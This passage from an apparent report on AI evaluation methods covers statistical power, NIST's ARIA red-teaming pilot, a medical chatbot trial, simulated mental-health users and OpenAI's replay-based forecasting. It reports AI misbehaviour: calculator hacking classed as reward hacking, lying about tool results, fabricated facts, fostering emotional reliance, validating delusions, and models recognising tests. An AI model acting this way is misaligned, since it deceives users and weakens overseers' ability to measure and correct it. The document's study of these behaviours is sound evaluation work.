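The rule of three applies only when no failures occur, and some harms would occur even without the product. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller that was planned to include 1,250 patients. If none had developed liver problems, the rule would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected some liver problems in this population, so they added comparison groups.

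Comparing two groups takes far more people than bounding one rate. Suppose that a harm affects a share p₀ of people without a safeguard and p₁ with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many people:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

A trial needs roughly 23,500 people in each group to detect that a safeguard halves a harm from 2 in 1,000 people to 1 in 1,000. Researchers would expect only about 47 cases in the group without the safeguard and 24 in the group with it. If the harm is 100 times rarer, each group needs about 2.35 million people. By contrast, a trial needs fewer than 400 people per group to detect a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of students who pass an exam.

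Dobi and colleagues describe a partial solution for experiments on live products. Researchers label a random sample of items, use the labels to convert risk scores into estimated probabilities of a violation, and compare those probabilities between the groups. This uses every item instead of only the few confirmed violations. It could mislead if the safeguard changes how the score relates to the harm, for example by prompting users to describe their distress less openly.

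### Clustering

These calculations assume that each person adds independent information. Students in the same class share a teacher and influence one another, so their results tend to be similar. If a trial assigns whole classes of *m* students to each condition, researchers have to multiply the sample size by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here *r* is the correlation between students in the same class. With classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the exam trial would need about 1,300 students per group, or 53 classes. Recruiting more classes helps much more than recruiting larger ones, because at this correlation a class of any size provides no more information than ten independent students.

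Conversations cluster too, because the same person may return many times. If 3,000 conversations without a failure came from 300 users with ten each, and the correlation within users was 0.3, they would give about as much information as 810 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.37% instead of 0.1%. Researchers can account for clustering by resampling whole clusters when they calculate confidence intervals. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, compared the contents of reviews in pairs and resampled whole papers instead of individual pairs.

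A trial with 400 people in each group can measure common outcomes, such as exam passes or improved symptoms. But if none of the 400 people who used a chatbot came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 133. Measuring rarer harms requires logs of many thousands of conversations, or a sample chosen to include more risky ones.

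## Tests with recruited people and with simulated users

Researchers can run a test with recruited people or with language models playing the users. Recruited people make their own decisions, but tests usually include too few of them to reveal rare failures. Simulated users are cheap enough to run thousands of times.

### The ARIA pilot

NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) puts each application through scripted prompts, red teaming and field testing. Five organisations submitted seven applications to its pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The applications were chatbots for three everyday scenarios. In TV Spoilers, the chatbot had to discuss a television series without giving away anything beyond the episode the user had reached. In Meal Planner, it had to suggest food that suited the user's diet,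 allergies and preferences. In Pathfinder, it had to give accurate travel advice.

Each scenario had a guardrail, which in ARIA means a rule about what the application must share and what it must withhold. NIST counted both kinds of error, so a TV chatbot violated its guardrail if it revealed a later plot twist or refused to discuss an earlier one.

The model-testing scripts were short, with three prompts for TV Spoilers, five for Pathfinder and eight for Meal Planner. The meal script included requests for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, then for versions to suit a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone with coeliac disease. One request was for them "the more raw, the better". Red teamers were told to make the guardrails fail, and afterwards reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. Field testers used the chatbots for their own purposes, such as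 planning a trip they might take, and could send as many messages as they liked. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

Annotators then read the conversations and answered questions about them, such as whether the chatbot had violated a guardrail or given out-of-date information. The red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. Greenberg and colleagues explain how NIST turned all these answers into one risk score:

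1. Convert each answer to a number from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk.
2. Combine the answers to the same question across sessions.
3. Combine the questions into an annotator score and a user score. (Model testing has no user score, because an engineer ran the script.)
4. Average those two scores to get a score for each level of testing.
5. Take the highest of the three levels as the overall score.

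NIST published the results for three applications:

| | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, since each is a different application doing a different task. But results also differ by level within a column. The meal planner did much worse on scripted prompts than with field testers, while the TV application did worse with field testers.

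Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the meal planner's results. Users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, the application may handle single scripted prompts badly, or the script may not resemble how people plan meals. Problems missed by users cannot explain most of the gap, because the annotators' own score also fell, from 6.30 in model testing to 3.56 in field testing. On the five questions annotators answered at both levels, their average fell even further, to 2.84. That leaves the application's handling of scripted prompts or the script. Greenberg and colleagues also caution that the high scores came from small samples. A few scripted conversations about hamburgers determined the overall score, because it is the highest of the scores from the three levels.

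The TV application's overall score was higher in field testing for a different reason, mainly the questionnaire. Testers gave middling ratings for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, each of which became a risk score of 5, but the risk score for having seen spoilers was 0. On the five shared questions, the application's average differed only slightly between model testing (2.29) and field testing (2.88), and on the question about guardrail violations it did better in field testing (3.26) than in model testing (5.00). The field testers seem to have been lukewarm about the product, which is not evidence that its safeguard was weaker in ordinary use.

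The field testing score also depended on how NIST averaged the questionnaire scores, which for the TV application were 5, 5, 5, 1.67 and 0. NIST used the median, 5, as the user score. Using the mean, 3.33, would have reduced the field testing score from 4.29 to 3.46, below the score for red teaming.

Even the annotators could not always tell whether a chatbot had violated its guardrail. In one set of 741 judgements, they were unable to decide in 111.

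The tasks are harmless stand-ins for more serious risks. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, explain that spoilers represent dangerous information, such as details of biological materials. The meal planner represents worse performance for some groups of users, and the travel task represents false statements made with confidence. The idea is that people may use similar methods to extract any kind of protected information. NIST can then study those methods without handling anyone's personal data or exposing testers to hazardous material.

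The pilot did not test whether results on the stand-ins apply to the real risks. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with weapons but rarely train them to conceal plot twists, so a chatbot might protect one kind of information much better than the other. A person who wants a weapon may also try harder than a volunteer who wants to know how a series ends.

In the pilot, field testers rated how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, which does not show whether they cooked it. The pilot also did not include versions of the applications without their guardrails, so it could not show how much the guardrails helped. With 19 field testers, NIST could not have measured a rare failure. NIST has continued to develop the approach and published a manual for planning such evaluations in September 2026.

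### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about medical symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action: self-care, a routine doctor's appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions that someone with those symptoms should consider.

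The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants imagined having the symptoms in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Most did this for two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

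The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which on average named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). This puts its success rate at naming one at no more than about 48%. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the symptoms were.

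### Where the correct answers got lost

The researchers searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows how far the correct answers got:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned by the chatbot in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

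On average, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often in conversation than when they had the full scenario. Participants named one in their final answers at least 34 points less often than the chatbots did in conversation, so the larger drop came between the chatbots' replies and the participants' final answers.

The chatbots did worse in conversation partly because participants left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the opening message gave only some of the information needed, and in 9 of those the participant never mentioned any more symptoms. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones.

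Small omissions by users could have serious consequences. Two people asked GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage. One also mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign, and GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room, whereas a doctor would probably have asked how the headache began. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of the model's inconsistency, but the two people had not given it the same information.

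The chatbots also made mistakes of their own. In two of the 30 conversations, the chatbot first answered correctly but added wrong suggestions when the user gave more details. Another chatbot recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

Participants then had to choose between the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbots mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. This is only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions, so participants could hardly tell the correct suggestions from the incorrect ones.

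A chatbot that asks better questions could recover some of the missing symptoms. To help people recognise the right suggestion, it might need to give fewer possibilities or explain more clearly which one matters most. Making the models more knowledgeable would do little for either problem, since they already named a relevant condition nearly every time they had the full scenario.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

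Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. The first used 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for humans. But a model's score on a topic was largely unrelated to how well people using it did on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer.

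The researchers then replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o. They gave the model a scenario and the two questions, and told it to use everyday language and get help from one of the three chatbots. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, considerably better than the human participants.

Simulated users reproduced part of the problem. They named conditions correctly about 34 percentage points less often than models given the full scenario, compared with a drop of at least 60 points for people. A developer who tested with simulated users would have expected trouble but underestimated it. Harvard Medical School describes a similar drop in earlier research, in which models were excellent at diagnosing from exam-style questions but struggled to diagnose from conversations.

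The simulated patients were also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten got it wrong, while people's results varied much more. The researchers fitted a regression line to test whether scenarios that were easier for simulated patients were also easier for people. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people did too, on average. For the course of action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulations had no apparent predictive value there.

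With only ten scenarios per model, these slopes are imprecise, but their confidence intervals extend no higher than about 0.6. The researchers added the comparison after preregistering the trial (publishing their plans in advance), and they tried only one way of simulating patients. They did not instruct GPT-4o to forget symptoms, describe them vaguely or doubt the advice. A simulated patient that did these things might be a better predictor, but developers would need data from real people to know how often to make it forget.

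### Objections to the trial

All three models are now more than two years old, and current models are far more capable. Newer models may ask better follow-up questions, which would help with missing information. They could also do better at identifying the right course of action, which the older models got wrong in over 40% of cases even when they had the full scenario. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them would do any better, which only a test with people can show.

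*ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports on an evaluation of a health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested the product with written cases, varying each in 16 ways, including by the patient's race and gender. The product was inconsistent in showing crisis alerts when a case described specific plans for self-harm. The evaluation found a failure in a newer system, but because the researchers wrote the cases, it cannot show what real patients would have left out or whether they would have followed the advice.

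Another objection is that the participants were not ill. Someone in pain has more reason to describe it carefully and can answer questions that a written scenario does not cover. But fear could make it harder to think clearly, and a real patient has no written summary of the relevant symptoms. The trial therefore cannot establish how often people with real symptoms would make mistakes. Bean and colleagues used scenarios to limit the risk to participants, and they recommend more realistic tests once chatbots succeed in tests like this one.

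The participants received only £2.25 each, so some may have rushed. This could have lowered the success rate in every group and exaggerated the gap between people and models working alone. Rushing is less likely to explain the difference between the chatbot users and the control group, because both had the same pay and tasks. Uneven dropout is also unlikely to explain it. Between 20 and 30 people left each group after the task began, with no sign that using a chatbot made people more likely to leave.

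The scoring may also have favoured the models. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, so a longer list was more likely to be correct. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, and a model asked for all the relevant conditions may well name more. The gap was much smaller for the course of action, where every answer had to be a single option, at about 12 percentage points or slightly more.

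These objections give little reason to trust the exam questions over the trial, but they do limit what the 34.5% figure means. It is the success rate of paid volunteers who imagined having symptoms and used 2024 models, and the rate among today's patients could be higher or lower. The trial also compared whole chatbots with people's usual sources of information, so it did not isolate the effect of any safeguard.

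### Clinicians in the role of patients

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a medical study with more than 300,000 real interactions. This appears to be *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, which matches in size and subject. The study tested an AI agent from the company Hippocratic AI that educates patients, follows up with them and handles administrative tasks, but does not diagnose. Bhimani (2025), the company's chief medical officer, reports that 6,234 licensed US clinicians, nearly all of them nurses, evaluated 307,038 calls, or about 49 each.

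The callers were probably clinicians playing patients. The researchers modelled the study on red teaming, and they describe engaging nurses and physicians to find errors in successive versions of the agent. If the callers were clinicians, "real interactions" is misleading, because the conversations did not involve real patients.

This matters in light of the Oxford trial. A nurse who pretends to have a headache knows that sudden onset is important and will probably mention it. A nurse would also notice bad advice that a patient might follow. Clinicians are good at spotting medical errors, but their calls may not reveal failures that begin with a patient's vague description.

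The share of calls with correct medical advice rose from about 80.0% for the earliest version of the agent to 99.38% for the latest. Over three versions, advice that could cause minor harm fell from 1.32% to 0.13% and then 0.07%. Concerns about severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10%, then fell to 0.00%, which the study describes as elimination. By the rule of three, even 100,000 calls with the latest version and no severe-harm concerns would be compatible with a rate of 3 in 100,000, and reviewers may have missed some errors. Hippocratic AI also had a commercial interest in a good result.

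These figures are weak evidence of an evaluation gap because they compare versions of the agent with each other, not with what a benchmark would have predicted. They are better evidence that thousands of expert testers can help a developer find and correct errors, though they cannot show which safety method was responsible for the improvement.

### Simulated users in mental health

Researchers cannot ethically recruit people with psychosis and have chatbots encourage their delusions, but they can have a language model play the patient. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this with a framework called SIM-VAIL in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*.

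Thirty simulated users each combined one of five psychological vulnerabilities with one of six aims. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment. The aims included getting the chatbot to confirm a distorted belief, approve a risky plan or become a source of emotional dependence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, making 810 conversations. Each lasted up to ten turns, with a turn being one message and one reply. LLM judges scored the chatbots from 1 to 10 on concerning behaviour and 12 other measures related to mental health.

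The models' concerning behaviour was most severe with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and it increased as conversations went on. Some replies that would be supportive in another context reinforced the simulated user's problem, for instance by validating a paranoid belief. Simulated users without a vulnerability received less concerning replies, even though they had the same six aims. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except xAI's Grok models.

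Simulation also let researchers test a safety method in a way they could not with real people. Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first reply that scored at least 7 in a conversation with a safer one, then continued the conversation from both the original reply and the safer one. Over the next five turns, replies after the safer version scored about 0.4 points lower on average.

Since the two conversations were the same up to that point, this is good evidence that the replacement caused the improvement. But the improvement was small for a ten-point scale, and it depended on how the simulated user reacted. A real person might have argued more, calmed down or closed the app.

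### What simulated conversations can establish

Like a red team's success rate, the SIM-VAIL results do not show how often chatbots behave this way in ordinary use. The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, and they could end the conversation once they succeeded. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their findings as a "risk floor" because 30 profiles cannot represent every kind of patient. That is reasonable if it means that other dangers probably exist, but the results do not show that real users encounter failures at least this often.

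The researchers asked 27 clinicians to check the scores and the realism of the conversations. Across 488 ratings of concerning behaviour, the correlation between the clinicians and the LLM judge was 0.49. The correlation between clinicians was 0.41. The judge therefore agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but neither correlation is high, partly because clinicians do not share a clear standard for what counts as concerning.

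The clinicians rated 44% of the exchanges as reading like genuine ones, another 36% as broadly plausible, and only 1% as clearly artificial. But while a clinician can judge from an exchange whether a patient might write such a message, it is much harder to judge how many patients would write it or whether they would keep pushing for ten turns. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients were also told to sound like ordinary people, and they still did far better than the people they replaced.

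The choice of language model to play the users and judge the replies can also affect the results. In a test where Claude models did both, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, 1.02. Its score rose to 1.9 when the researchers repeated its test with OpenAI's GPT-5 in both roles. Because this was still below the 3.02 that GPT-5 had received in the original test, they concluded that Claude's lead was not due to favouritism. However, they did not report retesting the other chatbots with GPT-5 in both roles. Those chatbots' scores might also have changed, so the comparison makes favouritism less likely but does not rule it out.

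Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested the models without the safeguards and instructions that companies add to their consumer products. The models may therefore have scored worse than the complete products would, and the products could rank differently. One of the study's leaders works for Microsoft, which paid for the clinicians' ratings and makes a competing chatbot that the study did not include.

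VERA-MH, the automated suicide-risk score that Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe, also uses simulated users. They differ in how much danger they are in and how openly they disclose it. This variety helps because a chatbot may respond well to an explicit statement but miss a hint.

A chatbot also needs to respond well to the danger it recognises. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), an article in TIME, describes research which found that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources. A test that measured only detection would have missed this. Tests with simulated users can count referrals, but they cannot measure whether people then call a crisis line or see a doctor.

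Simulated users are most useful for finding possible failures and for comparing versions of a chatbot under the same conditions. Before using them to estimate failure rates, researchers would have to show that simulated users behave like the people they represent. They would give both groups the same task and check whether the groups omit similar details, respond similarly to advice and run into trouble in the same scenarios. Researchers can recruit people for this comparison when the task involves everyday medical questions, but they would have to rely mostly on real users' past conversations with chatbots to check simulations of suicidal or psychotic users.

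## Replaying real conversations through an unreleased model

A developer can use past conversations with real users to test a new model before releasing it. OpenAI published a method for this, called deployment simulation, in June 2026. Researchers take conversations with the current model, delete the model's last reply and have the unreleased model write a new one. If the conversations are a representative sample, the share of new replies that go wrong is a forecast of how often the model will go wrong after release.

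Unlike a benchmark, a sample of real conversations contains situations in roughly the proportions in which they occur, including some that no benchmark designer would have thought of. Users never see the unreleased model's replies, so a bad one cannot hurt them.

### How the method works

The procedure that Williams and colleagues describe runs as follows:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
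2. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
4. Run an automated search through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
5. Add any new kinds to the list, then freeze the instructions for the LLM judges that will count each kind.
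6. Use the judges to measure how often each kind occurs in the replays. These rates, which are per reply and not per conversation, are the forecasts.
7. After release, run the same judges on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with the forecasts.

The last step is unusual for a safety test because it measures how accurate a forecast was. Researchers can compare a forecast of 36 harassing replies per 100,000 with the actual rate after release. They can't check a benchmark score this way because it doesn't predict anything about live use.

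The researchers tested the method on the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they reply. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search or claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking judged all the replies.

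For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made the forecasts retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they froze them before looking at what had happened in real use.

### Predicting which problems will grow

A developer deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know which problems will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared the replays with Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI already uses for such decisions. It consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave and covers nine categories of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether the real rate would rise or fall.

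| | Replays | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by at least 1.5 times (13 cases) | 12 | 7 |
| Rate changed by less (14 cases) | 8 | 9 |
| All 27 cases | 20 | 16 |

The replays' advantage comes entirely from the larger changes. These matter more to a developer, and many of the smaller ones could be due to chance. But the researchers sorted the cases by how much the real rates had changed, which a developer cannot know before release. Only four of the 13 larger changes came from the GPT-5.4 forecasts, and the replays predicted all four correctly.

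Extremism accounts for three of the six larger changes that Challenging Prompts missed. None of the models gave an unsafe reply to the test's extremism prompts, so it showed no change at any release. Excluding extremism, the replays were right for nine of the ten remaining changes and Challenging Prompts for seven. The real rates for extremism were very low, between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies, so they are based on few unsafe replies.

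Among the larger changes, the replays predicted the wrong direction only for sexual content in GPT-5.2. Both methods predicted a decrease, but the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

### Predicting the rates themselves

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. For a real rate of 10 per 100,000, that would mean a forecast of 15 or about 7. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

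Much of that high correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. A developer who assumed that each new model would behave like the last one would also get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the replays and 0.87 for copying GPT-5.2's rates.

In a preregistered test by Williams and colleagues, the replays did not beat this simple forecast. The replays were closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. The table shows some of the successes and failures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

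| | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The replays did best at forecasting lying about tools, which means misstating or inventing what a tool returned. This became three times as common with GPT-5.4, and the forecast was almost exactly right. The replays did worst on fabricated facts, where GPT-5.2's rate was much closer than the forecast to GPT-5.4's actual rate.

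The researchers give two reasons for the overall result. GPT-5.4 resembled GPT-5.2 in many respects, so assuming no change was hard to beat. The replays were also biased, which reduced their accuracy most where little had changed. Their estimates were closer to the real rates than the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine.

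The forecasts also tended to underestimate how often GPT-5.4 would produce disallowed content. They were too low in eight of the 11 categories and too high in two. Emotional reliance, which means encouraging a user to depend unhealthily on the chatbot, was three times as common as forecast.

The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release they improved the replay system and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. They then found and corrected two mistakes in the figures they were comparing the replays with, both of which had made the replays look better.

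| Forecasts | Closer than GPT-5.2's rates | Closer than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Revised after release, results unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected after seeing the results | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Here *p* is the chance of an average advantage at least this large if the replays were no better. The forecasts made before release did not pass either test at the usual 5% level. In the final figures, the replays did better than Challenging Prompts, but the researchers warn against treating this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

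### Calculator hacking

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched the web. A user could reasonably think that the model had looked something up. OpenAI classes the behaviour as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards in training without doing what its developers wanted.

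Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period. Their automated search found it in conversations replayed through GPT-5.1, so the method could have alerted OpenAI before release. The old conversations did not need to contain the behaviour, because the new model produced it in its own replies. This result is encouraging, but it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about. Williams and colleagues call it limited evidence that the search would catch other new problems.

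The forecast of how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4 was much less successful. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The real rate had tripled from 11 in GPT-5.2, while the forecast suggested that the behaviour would nearly disappear.

To find out why forecasts went wrong, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Let *A* be the rate of some misbehaviour when GPT-5.4 replays conversations from GPT-5.2, *B* the rate when it replays its own conversations, and *R* its real rate. Then:

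A / R = (A / B) × (B / R)

The left side is the full error of the forecast. A/B is the part due to changes in what users wrote, because the model and the replay system are the same in both rates. B/R is the part due to the replay system, because the model and the traffic are the same. The two parts can cancel out. For example, the forecast will be right by luck if the replay system halves a rate and the change in traffic doubles it.

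The largest errors came mostly from the replay system. If it had reproduced the live product perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The replay system must therefore have understated calculator hacking by a factor of at least eight (21 divided by 2.5), even when replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the system generated replies with different software from the live product's, a problem they have since fixed.

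This is better for OpenAI than the opposite result, because engineers can repair a replay system but cannot stop users from changing what they write. A developer can also measure B/R before a release by replaying the current model's own conversations. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.5 when it prepared to release GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to attribute to chance.

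OpenAI now also bases its forecasts on a comparison between replays of the new model and replays of the old one, so that a bias affecting both will largely cancel out. It expected GPT-5.6 Sol to produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer disallowed responses on mental health. It saw no calculator hacking in the replays. Given the earlier underestimate, this result is reassuring only if the repaired system now reproduces the behaviour when the model has it.

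OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay system too much. Each such change makes the record of past accuracy less informative about the next forecast, even though it may well improve the system.

Williams and colleagues found that the real rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week while one model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI was adjusting system prompts during these periods, so users may not have caused the variation. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, although their own forecasts used a longer period.

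### Whether models recognise a replay as a test

A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete conversations and label each one as ordinary use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays as evaluations. For six groups of traditional evaluations, including mathematics problems, coding tasks and tests for deceptive behaviour, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

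GPT-5.2 mostly identified tests by obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". In most of the real conversations it mistook for tests, people seemed to be trying out ChatGPT's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

The researchers also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote before its replies. They found explicit mentions of being tested for alignment in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replays, compared with 26.8% of cases in a set of tests for scheming (secretly pursuing aims the developers would not approve of).

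Replays look much better than artificial tests in these results, but OpenAI points out that many of its traditional evaluations also draw on real traffic and do not have this problem. The comparison did not include Challenging Prompts, the test that replays outperformed on larger changes. The similar figures for replays and real traffic are unsurprising, since a replay is a real conversation in which only the final reply is new.

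A newer model gave less reassuring results on a different kind of task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the company's coding agent, Codex. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. These percentages are not comparable with the 5.4% and 5.1% above, which came from a model that was asked to spot tests.

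The original traffic came from several models, so Astra may mention tests more often than they do, even in real use. It may also have detected something artificial about the replays. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, and 57% fewer when the researchers excluded every task in which either model had stated a suspicion that it was being tested. Stated suspicions therefore do not explain Astra's better result, although suspicions missing from the models' reasoning still could.

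### Replaying work that uses tools

Replaying a chat requires only its text. Replaying an AI agent's task is harder because the agent may use tools to search files, run programs and send requests over a network, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. Its next step depends on what those tools return. By the time of a replay, files or websites may have changed, and the new model may request something that the old one never did.

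Fully reconstructing the environment of the original conversation is often impossible. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems would be dangerous, because it could delete data or leak secrets during the test.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, this simulator writes a plausible response. The researchers gave it four aids:

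- the original conversation, so that it can return the original result when the new model issues the same command
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where it can run commands
- a searchable database of past commands and the responses to them
- read-only access to network services, so that it can look things up without changing anything

Researchers tested the simulator on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 was the new model. A judge based on GPT-5.4 compared two endings to the same task, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. If the two were indistinguishable, it would pick the simulated ending half the time. The judge picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had no aids and in 49.5% when the simulator had all four.

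That is almost exactly parity, but only for this judge. The researchers had refined the simulator's and judge's instructions over eight rounds, and a stronger judge might notice more. In OpenAI's later tests, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated ending won 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The judge, models and tasks all differed from the earlier test, so these figures do not show that the simulator got worse.

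A simulated tool response can be realistic and still be wrong. If the simulator invents a plausible error message where the real system would have granted access, the replay will not show what the new model would have done with that access. The original conversation is also least useful when the new model acts very differently from the old one, which is probably when surprises are most likely.

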